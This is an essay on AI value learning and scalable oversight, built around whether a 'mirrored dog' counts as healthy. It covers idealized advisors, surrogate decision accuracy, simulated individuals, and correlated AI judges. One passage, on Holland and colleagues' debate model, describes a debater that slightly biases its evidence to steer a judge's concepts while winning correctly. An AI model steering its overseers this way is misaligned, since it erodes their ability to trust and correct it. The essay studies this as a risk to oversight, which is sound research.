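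He hopes a sensible person would use J in better ways. To learn whether White can win from a position, she could ask J about each position one move later. If those answers are right, hers will be too, so by working back from finished games she could in principle play perfectly. She could also look for flaws in an argument by checking every step, or ask J which methods suit a question and what she has overlooked. With a few days for each question, one version of her could call a biochemist. That would give her a better chance with the mirrored dog than the copies who knew no more chemistry than she did, although someone would still have to think to ask about food.

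### The four-year-old and the virus

Christiano raises several doubts about his own definition. A four-year-old also has a considered judgment about political economy, but it is probably no better than the child's first reaction, because the child does not know what to ask J and could not use the answers. An adult with only a few seconds per question would have much the same problem. If reflection fails for them, a much wiser being might think it fails for us too.

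He replies that there may be a threshold. An adult knows to ask "How should I approach this question?" and can absorb the answer in a few days. Chess makes this plausible, because a four-year-old with access to J would still play terribly, while an adult would probably play perfectly. He adds that even without a threshold, our considered judgment would likely be much wiser than we are.

The chess comparison is less reassuring for a word like "healthy". The rules of chess determine who has won, so every line of play ends in a result that a careful player can get right. If the owner asks J whether dependence on imported food matters, J can only return what she would conclude after asking J more questions. Those questions may lead to facts about dogs, but they could also lead back to the one she started with.

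Christiano also worries about a text V so persuasive, or so confusing, that anyone who reads it while working on any question gives V as the answer. If J always returned V, she would read V whenever she consulted J and then answer V herself, so J = R[J] would hold. He thinks anything this extreme is unlikely, because she can answer some questions without consulting J and would hardly answer those with V. He worries more about milder versions, especially if she searches through huge numbers of possible answers, because the most convincing one she finds may be false.

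He would respond with very heavy checking, which takes no real time or effort when the person doing it is hypothetical. That person could spend a few days checking each step, and a few more checking each check. He compares this to computing with unreliable parts, where error correction works only if it removes errors faster than it introduces them. If people are not reliable enough for that, he would allow only questions that depend on simpler ones, so that no answer can support itself. This would rule out V and the copied "healthy", but it would also stop the owner from going back and forth between her principles and her reactions to particular dogs, which is how many people decide what they think.

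### Estimating answers that nobody has given

A learner cannot look up J, but it could try to predict it. Christiano assumes a very good prediction algorithm, Predict, which reads a log L of past questions and answers and predicts the next entry. To estimate the owner's considered judgment about Q, the system adds Q to the log and asks what comes next:

J(Q) = Predict(L + Q)

It does this 99% of the time. In the other 1%, it runs a training round, in which the owner actually spends a few days on a question, consulting this same J whenever she wants, and the system records the question and her answer in the log. If Predict is perfect, it predicts what she would answer with J's help, so J(Q) = R[Q | J] and the definition is satisfied. She answers only a small fraction of the questions herself, and predictions replace the rest of the infinite regress of consultations.

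An imperfect Predict causes trouble if the training questions are random files. Almost all random files are gibberish, so a predictor could be right about 99.999% of them and still be wrong about every question that makes sense. The owner might also answer a sensible question differently than if someone had simply asked her. If she knew that her questions came from coin flips, a clear question about the methods of science would make her suspect that something strange was going on.

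To fix this, Christiano trains Predict on the kind of question that J receives. While the owner works on a training question, she puts many questions to J, and the system picks one of these at random. It writes that question into the log after a 1, which means "predict a question", whereas a 0 means "here is a question, predict the answer". The system then draws its next training question from Predict(L + [1]), which is its best guess at what someone working on a problem would ask. If those guesses are good, the training questions and the real ones come from the same distribution.

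This helps less with disambiguation queries than with ordinary questions. A predictor can match a distribution well overall and still be wrong about a rare part of it, and the learner's queries target rare cases. Suppose the predictor is wrong about mirrored animals, which account for ten of the learner's queries. If each query has a 1% chance of going to the owner for a real answer, the chance that at least one of the ten does is just under 10%. The learner could send her its most unusual queries more often, if it can identify which ones are unusual for the predictor.

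### Ideal advisors

Moral philosophers have used hypothetical people in a similar way, mostly to explain what makes a life good for someone. Norlin (1995), in a review of Connie Rosati's work, describes the full-information accounts that Rosati was attacking. On these accounts, a person's good is, roughly, whatever she would choose for herself if she completely understood, in imagination as well as intellect, her own situation and the lives open to her.

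A simple version equates a person's good with what she would want if she knew everything, but that knowledge would change her interests. She might want to work on a difficult mathematical problem, for example, which may have nothing to do with a good life for the person she started as. Peter Railton's version therefore treats the informed self as an advisor to the actual one. On his account, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning.

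The same change is useful for labels. An owner who had learned all of veterinary science might use "healthy" as vets do. The learner should ask her which label the original owner ought to give, in the original owner's sense of the word. She would then have to interpret someone else's concept as well as apply her knowledge, and she might do it badly, since experts often have trouble remembering how beginners think.

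Rosati doubted that such an advisor has any authority. She argued that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and a self transformed by information may have lost that connection. According to Beaulieu's thesis on her objections, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, part of her complaint is that these theories identify a person with her current motives, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals can count among her motives. This would help an owner who wants to be less sentimental about dogs, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give the ideal against the sentiment.

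Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* questions whether one person could have all the required information. You may need to have lived a life to know what it is like, and part of what some lives are like comes from not knowing the alternatives. Someone who had lived in a city, for example, could not find out what it is like to grow up in an Amish community knowing nothing else. The difficulty is smaller for a single label, because the owner does not need to compare entire lives to classify a dog. It could still come up, since a person who has watched a dog starve may be unable to see the question as she did before.

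### Which self to ask

Even if a fully informed version of you is possible, there may be many such versions. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the view that you should value whatever an idealized version of you would value. In one easy case, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot with no feelings. If he knew this, he would stop caring about it in that way. Better information would correct his mistake, much as it would correct that of the owner who thinks the mirrored dog can eat.

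Most cases are messier, because people have conflicting desires and no stored list of what they ultimately want. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who prefers a universe full of tiny mirrored machines to one full of happy puppies and cannot explain why in terms the present Carlsmith could follow. This version may have seen something precious, or it may have gone wrong. He also considers a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns its readers into egoists. A process that gave him all information would presumably include the novel, and afterward he would approve of having read it.

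Something has to determine which changes count as idealizing, and Carlsmith finds problems with each candidate. The facts don't determine a single procedure, because "full information" leaves open the order in which a person learns things and how she settles conflicts between her values. Her present preferences about how to reflect may also conflict, and if they decide the matter, she can never be wrong about them. Asking which procedure her idealized self would choose is circular, and almost any procedure, even brainwashing, could produce someone who endorses it. More checking doesn't settle the question either, because if ten copies of Carlsmith thought for a thousand years, he could always ask why there weren't a hundred copies or why they didn't have a billion years.

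Yudkowsky, one of the researchers behind the 2016 MIRI agenda, proposed the best-known use of idealization in AI alignment. Under his coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, where those wishes agreed. Carlsmith's worry applies here, since many people are torn about who they wish they were. In *Position*, a paper on whose values AI should follow, Kazeev and Phan (2026) prefer to hold AI systems to external standards on matters such as factual accuracy, and to let people's values differ within those limits. For the owner, this would mean checking the biochemistry against the evidence and idealizing her only on questions that facts can't settle.

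Christiano limits idealization differently. Someone who had to judge an entire future, perhaps billions of years long, might first need to become radically wiser. But she needs to know only what an AI knows to judge one of its actions. If a diamond is in one of two boxes, she can tell the AI which to open by working out which is more likely to hold the diamond, given the AI's evidence. Similarly, the owner could answer a query well if she understood everything the learner knew about the dog. She would not need a vastly larger brain, although understanding everything a very capable learner knows might itself be hard.

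### One dog and four idealized owners

We can use the mirrored dog to test the objection that different idealizations give different answers. Here are four ways the owner might reflect, none obviously unreasonable, and the label each might lead her to.

| How she reflects | No mirror food for sale | Mirror food for sale |
|---|---|---|
| An afternoon with a biochemist | Not healthy | Cannot say |
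| Ten years of veterinary training | Not healthy | Healthy, like a dog on a special diet |
| Ten years of looking after dogs that need imported food | Not healthy | Not healthy, after a few late deliveries |
| A thousand copies of her who debate and then vote | Not healthy | Depends on the voting rule |

The objection is weak when there is no food the dog can eat. Each of these owners learns that the dog will starve, and only a very strange course of reflection would lead her to call it healthy anyway. The original owner got this case wrong because she lacked that fact, so idealization is useful exactly where she needed more information.

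When mirror food is for sale, the answers differ, and it is not obvious that more information would make them agree. The vet and the carer could read each other's notes and still disagree about how much a late delivery matters. A woman who trained as a vet for ten years and then cared for the dogs for ten might reach a different answer from a woman who did the same things in the opposite order. Carlsmith allows that such paths may eventually converge, or that most of them may agree even if a few do not. Nobody has tested how often either happens.

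A cautious learner can make some use of the disagreement. If I is a set of reasonable idealizations, it can apply the same test to them that it applies to its surviving rules:

label x "yes" only if every i in I answers "yes", and "no" only if every i in I answers "no"

In all other cases it records "cannot say". The dog with no food gets a "no", and the dog on imported food gets no label, which is probably what the original owner's concept supports. The learner then needs only a set of idealizations wide enough to reveal disagreement and narrow enough to exclude brainwashing, so it doesn't have to find the one correct idealization.

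Unanimity can be weak evidence, though. If every procedure in I includes a course in veterinary science, all the resulting owners may call the dog on imported food healthy because they learned the same professional habit, even though the original owner's concept left the matter open. The learner would also have to predict all of these people's answers, and if it used one Predict for everyone, a single mistake about mirrored dogs could appear in every answer. Using different predictors might help, as might including some real people who have spent an afternoon with a biochemist.

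Someone still has to choose the set, and Carlsmith concludes that this falls to the actual person. Her hypothetical selves cannot tell her what to value unless she decides to let them. The owner could decide to trust the version of herself who spent an afternoon with a biochemist, but to hear the reasons of the version with ten years of training before accepting that version's label. If those reasons make sense to her, she can adopt the label as her own. If she can't follow them, she is in the same position as Carlsmith with his galaxy-sized self, when he felt drawn to the puppies.

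## Whether the helped answer still matches what the person meant

Suppose the reasons make sense to the owner, and she adopts the label that a version of herself with ten years of training would give. She now believes the label and can defend it, but it may not reflect what she meant by "healthy" when she labelled a few ordinary dogs, which is what the learner's query was meant to establish.

### Three things a label can report

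Her label could reflect what she meant when she gave the examples, what she would say after learning more, or what she ought to say if there is a better way to use the word. All three give the same label for most dogs, so usually nobody has to choose between them.

When a patient can no longer speak, doctors in many places ask a relative for a "substituted judgment", meaning the decision the patient would have made. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances and a moral claim that the decision matching the answer is the right one. According to *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, the standard also ties the decision to the values patients held when they could last choose for themselves. A relative can therefore take account of a diagnosis the patient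 never heard about, but is not supposed to improve the patient's values. A similar standard would be sensible for a helped label, which could take account of new facts but should keep the person's original concept.

Help can affect the owner's answer about the mirrored dog in several ways. One is by adding a fact, as when a biochemist tells her that the dog will starve and she changes "healthy" to "not healthy". She already thought a healthy dog must be able to eat, and was wrong only about whether this one could.

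If mirror-image food is on sale, she can know all the facts and still have no answer. She might decide that relying on one supplier is like having an allergy and say "healthy", or that it is like being on life support and say "not healthy". Either way, she has extended her concept to a case it had not settled.

Help can also replace the person's concept with a different one. Suppose an assistant tells her, accurately enough, that one common definition of health is the absence of disease, and that an animal with nothing suitable to eat is not yet ill. Impressed, she answers that yes, the mirrored dog is healthy when it leaves the operating table, even though there is no food for it anywhere. Despite knowing every relevant fact, she gives the same wrong answer she would have given without help.

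Of these, only adding a fact is clearly faithful to what she meant. An outside observer can't easily tell which has happened, because in each case she learns something true and then gives a label she believes.

### When an old word meets a new case

There is a good argument for counting extensions as faithful too. Someone who asks a robot to keep her dog healthy wants it to do so even in situations she hasn't thought of, so a robot that gave up whenever something new came along would not be following her instruction. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong points out that people extend concepts successfully all the time, and that often there is only one sensible way to do it. A car painted a new colour is still a car. Relativity changed the concept of energy somewhat, but the new concept is clearly continuous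 with the old one. His favourite moral example is the fairly direct extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women. He also doubts that human values have a true essence, and if he is right, a learner has no more faithful answer to wait for than a sensible extension.

However, an old concept can have several successors. Armstrong's example is temperature, which led both to a quantity that physicists define through energy and entropy and to the study of how hot or cold things feel. Someone who complained about the heat in 1500 did not mean one of these rather than the other. In the example of votes for women, Armstrong grants that the extension seems to contradict what the sentence's writers intended, so it looks more like an improvement on what they meant than a report of it.

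There is also a practical objection, because the learner treats each label as evidence about the rule behind the earlier examples. If the owner decides today that a dog on imported food is healthy, the learner discards rules that fitted everything she had meant until then. Those rules might have been right about other cases, such as a dog that needs a daily injection from a single factory.

A reasonable compromise is to count an extension as faithful when it is the only sensible one given her examples and reasons. If several are sensible, the learner can still respect her choice, but should store it as a decision about that one case and not use it to delete rules.

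### Separating what she believes from what she values

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, formalize the difference between a mistaken belief and a different value. One of their starting points is an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people thought it had grasped the ball and gave positive feedback. A learner with an accurate model of their beliefs could attribute the feedback to grasping, which is what they wanted.

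In the model, a person cares about a list of features. For each outcome x, λ(x) gives the true strength of every feature, and ε(x) gives the strengths she believes are there. Her values R assign a number to each feature. To evaluate an outcome, she multiplies each strength by its value and adds up the results:

true value of x = λ(x) · R

her score for x = ε(x) · R

Suppose the dog's owner scores outcomes this way and cares about two features. She values a sound body at 2 and being able to live on the available food at 5.

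| Dog | True features (sound body, can eat) | What she believes | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 7 |
| Mirrored dog, no food for sale | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 7 |
| Dog allergic to every food for sale | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 2 |

A learner that took her first two scores at face value would infer that a sound body is worth 7 and being able to eat is worth nothing, because the mirrored dog can't eat and scored just as well. A learner with an accurate model of her beliefs could infer only that the two values add up to 7, so they could be 2 and 5, or 7 and 0. She understands that the allergic dog can't eat, so her score of 2 for it shows that a sound body alone is worth 2 and being able to eat is worth 5. The learner can then work out that the mirrored dog is worth 2, although she has never judged it correctly. Lang and Forré give a similar example about computer code, in which an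 evaluator misses a security flaw in one program but notices the flaw in a second, and her judgment of the second is enough to recover her values.

What the scores leave open is the ambiguity. If D is the difference between two sets of values, her scores can't tell them apart when ε(x) · D is zero for every case she scores. The ambiguity consists of all the differences that such a D could make to the true values:

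ambiguity = { λ · D, where ε(x) · D = 0 for every x she scores }

For the first two dogs, D could be (5, −5), which changes none of her scores but changes the true value of the mirrored dog by 5.

Amplification removes the ambiguity. Lang and Forré assume that an amplified person can score every outcome and sees each one as it is, so ε = λ. Any D that doesn't affect her scores therefore doesn't affect the true values either.

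This result depends entirely on the assumption that ε = λ, which is what amplification is supposed to achieve. A tree of questions about the dog's organs would leave ε as wrong as before. The model also treats R as fixed, and this matters more for fidelity. Suppose the help corrects the owner's beliefs but also changes her values from R to some new R*, as the textbook definition of health did when it persuaded her that eating was irrelevant. Her scores would all equal λ(x) · R*. The ambiguity would still be zero, and the learner would recover R* exactly, with no sign that her values had changed.

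Lang and Forré propose leaving the person as she is and modeling her beliefs. One version, which they call the most speculative part of the proposal, would prompt an AI model to take in each case as a "typical human evaluator" would. A typical evaluator might know more chemistry than this owner, or less. Since R contains a number for every feature, the model also cannot represent a feature she has never made up her mind about. If "depends on imported food" is on the list, R already contains her value for it, and the learner only has to infer that value.

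### The learner that never has to stop

The online discussion that produced the mirrored dog also included an argument against expecting too much from easy labels. Suppose a learner, given correctly labelled easy cases, never answers "yes" when the truth is "no" and always finds at least one true "yes" outside the easy set. It could safely add that new "yes" to the labelled cases and repeat the process until no cases were left, so a small set of easy labels would eventually be enough to answer every case.

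This learner would eventually have to work out that mirroring ruins a dog but not a diamond, which depends on what people want from dogs and diamonds. The labels covered only simple factual questions, so it is unclear where the learner would get information about values.

The argument's proponents did not think anyone could build such a learner. They hoped to show that no learner could satisfy both guarantees, but they did not find a proof. One gap in the argument is that the process might never reach an interesting case. A learner that classifies essays could spend forever on copies of essays it already understands, each with one more blank space at the end, and satisfy both guarantees each time.

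Repetition can't be the source of the information, because a learner that labels its own examples gains no new evidence. A simpler argument, which doesn't involve repetition, starts with two owners who give identical labels for every ordinary dog but disagree about whether a dog on imported food is healthy. A learner given only those labels must treat the owners alike, so if it answers "yes" for the dog on imported food, it will be wrong about one of them. To keep its guarantee, it must decline to say "yes" for either.

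One reply was that this would also rule out ordinary machine learning, since somebody who labels cats and dogs could always have had some stranger distinction in mind. But ordinary machine learning isn't guaranteed to work in every case, and it works because its designers start from assumptions about which rules are natural. Those assumptions carry information about people. Armstrong describes unlabelled data as another source. In a simple test, every image labelled "zero" shows two 0s, one above the other, and every image labelled "one" shows two 1s arranged the same way. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a computer could equally well use any curve of either digit. A learner can use unlabelled images with a 0 above a 1 to find out which features vary separately in practice, but not which of the two digits the person had in mind.

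Others in the discussion replied that a concept doesn't have to cover every case. It can return "yes", "no" or nothing, and a learner that extends it safely will stop where it returns nothing. A planner can then stick to outcomes that are clearly fine. The two guarantees no longer lead to a learner that answers everything, because some cases have no answer.

The proponents objected that knowing where to halt also takes knowledge of values. That is fair, but the learner may need less of this knowledge than the objection implies. Suppose every pilot at a paragliding event has either both a licence and experience or neither, and then an experienced pilot arrives from abroad without a licence. A learner can notice that licence and experience no longer go together and refuse to classify the newcomer, without knowing which one the organizers care about. It still needs some idea of which features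 could matter, because the unlicensed pilots may also all have been called John, Sarah or Kelly, and a different name shouldn't make it halt.

The acceptance rule for a conservative concept already halts in this way, and it will halt at the mirrored dog if H contains a rule about food.

### Finding an answer or making one up

A helped owner may be able to supply information that the labels lack, because she has memories and reactions that never went into them. Suppose she hears about the deliveries of mirror food, remembers an earlier dog whose medicine ran out one winter, and says "not healthy" at once. Her answer probably reflects something she already meant. But if she would have said "healthy" had the assistant started with diabetic dogs and insulin, then the assistant's choice of opening decided the label, and it's hard to see how the label could reflect anything she meant before.

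*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence that people often form their preferences while they are answering. In one classic experiment, people were more likely to prefer a medical treatment when they heard the odds of surviving than when they heard the equivalent risk of dying. Preferences also vary depending on whether people are asked to choose between options, rate them or price them. Choosing can itself change what people want. They often come to value the option they took more and the one they turned down less, especially when their first preference was weak or uncertain.

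An owner facing a case that her concept does not settle probably has only a weak preference. If she picks "healthy", she may well come to like that answer, and a week later she will sincerely say it is what she thinks, just as she would have if she had picked the opposite. She is entitled to decide what she wants for her dog in this way, but it would be a mistake to treat her decision as evidence of what she meant by her earlier labels.

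Help can also shift a person's concept while leading her to the right answer to the question at hand. Holland and colleagues study this possibility in a mathematical model of debate. One debater biases its estimates by too little for the opponent to challenge successfully. The bias hardly affects who wins, but over many rounds it can convey a lot about something the judge was not asked to decide. In their example, a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe picks evidence that also points to neglected maintenance. They suggest letting the opponent challenge a run of small biases in the same direction, which catches more of this bias but gives the judge more to check.

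No people judged these debates, so the model shows only that a debater can steer a judge whose verdicts are correct. Bob could honestly win the debate about the unfed mirrored dog by showing that it will starve, while taking all his examples from late deliveries. The owner's label would be correct, but she would reach the query about imported food already inclined to say "not healthy".

### Relatives who answer for patients

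Copies in a tree, predictors and idealized selves all have to give the answer that one particular person would give. Relatives of patients face the same task, and researchers have often measured how well they do it. In a typical study, patients say which treatments they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and relatives separately guess their answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) draws on a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates (the people who answer for them). The surrogates were right about 68% of the time, and those the patients had chosen did no better than the next of kin the law would have assigned.

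Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a crude rule based on what most Americans want. It predicts that patients will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that they will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In the scenarios where they could compare the rule with surrogates, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%, so knowing the patient personally gave no measurable advantage over knowing what people in general prefer.

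Surrogates can score high on accuracy overall and still fail to predict what individuals want. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered emergency treatment for a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates were right 96% of the time because nearly every patient wanted the drug. They identified only one of the five who did not. When the choice was between the drug and a procedure to remove the clot, they identified two of the 19 patients who wanted the procedure. Across all four scenarios, raw agreement was 76.5%, but kappa, a measure on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was never above 0.18. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance, which is too strong for the 68% average but fits some of these scenarios.

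The evidence is mixed on whether talking beforehand helps surrogates. Shalowitz and colleagues report that discussing treatment preferences did not make them more accurate. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* includes a study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with a large gain in accuracy, and another in which surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about values. *I Wish I Knew* reports that discussions seem to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know, without making them more accurate. That would be worse for a cautious learner, because it would get labels no better than guesses in place of abstentions.

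Some surrogates don't try to predict what the patient would choose. Of 26 experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, five said they had decided according to the patient's best interests, although they had been asked what the patient would say. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. It also cites a review in which relatives predicted better when researchers specifically told them to decide as the patient would. A helper who answers for the dog's owner should likewise be told to answer as the owner would.

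Roughly 30% of patients change their own preferences in ways that are hard to predict, so some of the 32% error may come from patients who would have answered differently a month later.

### Language models that imitate one person

A language model can study far more of what a person has said than most relatives could remember. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes the best-known attempt to simulate people from such records, in which Park and colleagues used long interviews and surveys. The simulations predicted people's answers to a general social survey 86% as accurately as those people repeated their own answers two weeks later. Predictions based only on demographics, such as age and sex, reached 74%.

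*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains how a score like this can look better than it is. The paper splits each answer into the average answer to that question and the individual's deviation from it. A simulation that gave the average answer for everyone would score well without capturing any differences between individuals. In four public datasets, predicting the average beat the language models every time, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The models' predictions accounted for 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in how individuals deviated from the average.

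In one dataset, about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, around four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation in their deviations was stable, so the deviations were not just noise. Some of this stable variation came from people who gave higher answers to everything, but most of it was specific to the question, as when somebody likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander. The language model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%.

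A disambiguation query is meant to elicit this question-specific part. The learner can find out by other means what most people would say about a dog on imported food. The purpose of asking the owner is to find out how her view differs. Based on these results, a simulated owner would mostly give the typical owner's view and present it as hers.

More data about a person helped only a little. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reported an accuracy of 0.748 for simulations based on people's full records, 0.746 for those based on demographics, and 0.629 for random answers. In the larger of the two comparisons by Ahn and colleagues, training the model on human answers increased the spread of simulated answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread. This made the simulated crowd look much more realistic, but the model recovered less than half as much of the question-specific part as before.

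Choosing the right data may matter more than having a lot of it. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), a system searched the person's past answers for those relevant to each new question. This raised a small model's share of exactly correct answers from 57.3% to 62.3%. Ahn and colleagues also found that their model did much better on questions about people's support for policies than on other questions. The owner of a mirrored dog may never have said anything relevant to imported food, so a search may find nothing to use.

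### Three checks on a helped label

An AI can test whether help has changed what a person means by mixing cases she can judge alone in with the hard queries. It then compares the answers that she or her stand-in gives with help to the ones she gave unaided. If she used to call a dog that couldn't eat any food sold in shops unhealthy and now calls it healthy, the help has probably replaced her concept, unless she can point to a fact she had got wrong.

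Most easy cases make this check too easy to pass. Defining health as the absence of disease gives the same answer she does for nearly every dog in the park, and the learner only sends a query when its rules already give the same answers on the ordinary examples. The test cases need to separate the relevant features in ways she understands, as the dog with the allergies does. In Lang and Forré's model, easy cases are enough exactly when the features of every possible outcome are a weighted sum of the features of cases she understands. It also makes sense to score a stand-in separately on the cases where her own answer was unusual, because an overall figure could hide the kind of failure the stroke study found.

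Agreement between independent assistants is a second check. Two assistants could explain the dog's situation from different sources and in a different order, one beginning with insulin and the other with late deliveries. If the owner's label depends on which assistant she heard, her concept probably doesn't settle the case. But there is only one owner, and she will have heard the first assistant before she meets the second. The learner could give the assistants different but closely matched queries, or it could compare their separately written explanations before she sees either. Neither arrangement would reveal an error that the assistants share. Two language models that both lean towards the average person's answer will agree about what she means and may both be wrong.

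The learner can also explain its conclusion and ask whether she endorses it. Just asking "Do you agree?" is weak, since people tend to grow fond of what they have chosen, and an owner whose concept has changed will endorse the new one. It would be better to ask whether the label is what she meant all along, something she has come to think, or a decision she is making now, and to ask her for an earlier example or instruction that supports it. People are not very good at remembering what they used to think, so her earlier labels are better evidence than her memory. Her endorsement also can't make up for a fact nobody has told her.

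If any of these checks fails, the learner should record "cannot say". *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested a simple form of abstention, in which a simulated survey worker handed a question back to the real worker unless the model gave its answer a probability above 75%. It handed back 48.9% of the questions. But that probability measures the model's confidence in its prediction of what the owner would say, which could be high even when her concept does not settle the case.

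Abstention also doesn't help when every check passes but the label is still wrong. Suppose two assistants separately report that the mirrored dog's organs are sound, and neither considers what the dog can eat. The owner has answered all the familiar cases as she always did. She reads both reports, agrees that the dog is healthy, and says truthfully that this is what she has always meant by "healthy."

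## What wrong answers do to a conservative learner

The learner now receives the owner's sincere answer of "healthy" and cannot tell that it is wrong. One wrong label can harm even a learner that accepts a case only when every surviving rule accepts it, because labels decide which rules survive, and a wrong one can leave only rules that share a mistake.

### One wrong label and three rules

Suppose every example so far was an ordinary healthy dog, and three rules fit them all. Rule A accepts a dog if its organs look normal. Rule B, which is what the owner means, also requires that the dog can live on the available food. Rule C accepts any dog that has no organs from outside its own body. C is an odd idea of health, but the examples don't rule it out because none of the dogs had a transplant.

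| | Ordinary dog | Mirrored dog | Thriving dog with a transplanted liver | Dog with a failing heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Rule B (what she means) | yes | no | yes | no |
| Rule C | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Learner accepts, before any query | yes | no | no | no |
| Learner accepts, after a wrong yes on the mirrored dog | yes | yes | no | no |
| Learner accepts, after a wrong no on the transplant dog | yes | yes | no | yes |

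If the owner correctly answered "not healthy" for the mirrored dog, the learner would delete A and C and keep only B, the correct rule. Because she wrongly answers "healthy", it deletes B instead. A and C both accept the mirrored dog, so the learner now accepts it too.

Suppose the learner had asked about the transplant dog first. The owner assumes its body will reject the new liver, and answers "not healthy". This deletes A and B and leaves C, which accepts the mirrored dog, although nobody has said anything about mirrored dogs. C also accepts a dog whose own heart is failing, so in this example the wrong no does more damage than the wrong yes. Only "cannot say" would have kept all three rules, so an owner who says "no" whenever she is unsure is being less careful than she may think.

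A wrong no is much safer when the rules are nested, meaning that each stricter rule accepts a subset of what the looser ones accept. Suppose we replace C with a rule D that has both of B's requirements and also requires the dog to be under ten. If the owner wrongly rejects a healthy twelve-year-old, the learner deletes A and B and keeps D. It will then reject old dogs, but it will never accept one that is going to starve. A wrong yes is still dangerous, because if the owner calls the mirrored dog healthy, the learner deletes B and D and keeps A. The common view that a wrong no only makes the learner reject some good cases is therefore correct for nested rules. But a large set of candidate rules is unlikely to be nested, because different rules will depend on different features.

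Later correct answers may not repair the damage. After the wrong yes on the mirrored dog, a correct yes on the transplant dog deletes C and leaves only A. If the mirrored dog then starves and the owner changes her label to "not healthy", A is deleted too, leaving no rules. Read literally, the acceptance rule would accept everything, because "every surviving rule says yes" is trivially true when there are no rules. A designer should make the learner stop at this point and restore the deleted rules.

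A single wrong label can also break the KWIK guarantee, which holds only if the right rule stays among the candidates. Taylor and colleagues mention a 2011 version of KWIK learning that handles some cases in which no candidate rule is right. But the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of features, even when the rules are simple weighted sums.

### Surviving twenty questions

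A correct label never deletes the true rule, and a wrong label always does. If each label independently has a probability e of being wrong, the true rule survives k queries with probability

(1 − e)^k

Twenty queries are enough to pick one rule out of a million if each query removes half of those left, but the true rule survives only if every answer is right. If each answer independently has a 90% chance of being right, that happens about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). With labels as accurate as people's verdicts after reading a debate, about 58%, it would happen about once in 60,000 attempts.

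The obvious remedy is to ask several people and take a vote. A majority of three is wrong when at least two of them are wrong. If each person errs independently with probability e, this happens with probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³, or 2.8% when e is 10%.

| Who supplies each label | Chance that a label is wrong, % | Chance that the true rule survives 20 queries, % |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 10 | 12 |
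| Majority of three | 2.8 | 57 |
| Majority of five | 0.86 | 84 |
| Three people who must all agree, otherwise no label | 0.1 | 98 |

The last row leaves about 27% of queries unlabelled, and its apparent advantage depends on how the learner treats a split vote. If the learner counts anything short of three yeses as a "no", its wrong-yes rate is 0.1%, because all three people would have to be wrong about a case outside the concept. But three people who are each right 90% of the time will all say yes to a true instance only 73% of the time, so the learner gets a wrong no on the other 27%. If ten of the twenty queries are true instances, the true rule survives only about 4% of the time, which is worse than asking one person. A learner that accepts or rejects individual burritos could tolerate those missed instances, but one that deletes rules should record a split vote as "cannot say".

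All these figures assume that people make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that everyone shares one false belief, such as that a normal-looking body can live on normal food, and that it produces the wrong answer on 3% of queries. Then the true rule has at most a 0.97²⁰, or 54%, chance of surviving twenty queries, however many people vote. Requiring unanimity doesn't raise this limit, because everyone gives the same wrong answer on those queries.

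### Panels that are wrong together

AI judges are easier to assemble in large numbers than people, and researchers have measured how often their mistakes coincide. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI judges choose the better of two responses in 1,133 pairs with trusted labels. The judges were five small open models, each using two styles of prompt. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 would mean no linear relation and 1 would mean that they always erred together. If n is the number of judges and ρ is that average correlation, the effective number of independent judges is

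n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which is about 3.5 for this panel. The figure describes how much independent information the votes contain. It doesn't predict how often the majority will be right.

Better judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. Mixing strong and weak judges helped more, since the errors of a leading model and a small open one had an average correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right less often (91.5%) than the majority of the three strong judges from different companies (93.3%).

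A low correlation does not prove safety either. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation can fall while the majority becomes less reliable. They suggest using a small set of trusted examples to choose a voting method. For a dog's owner, those examples would have to include cases like the mirrored dog, and she cannot supply trusted labels for those.

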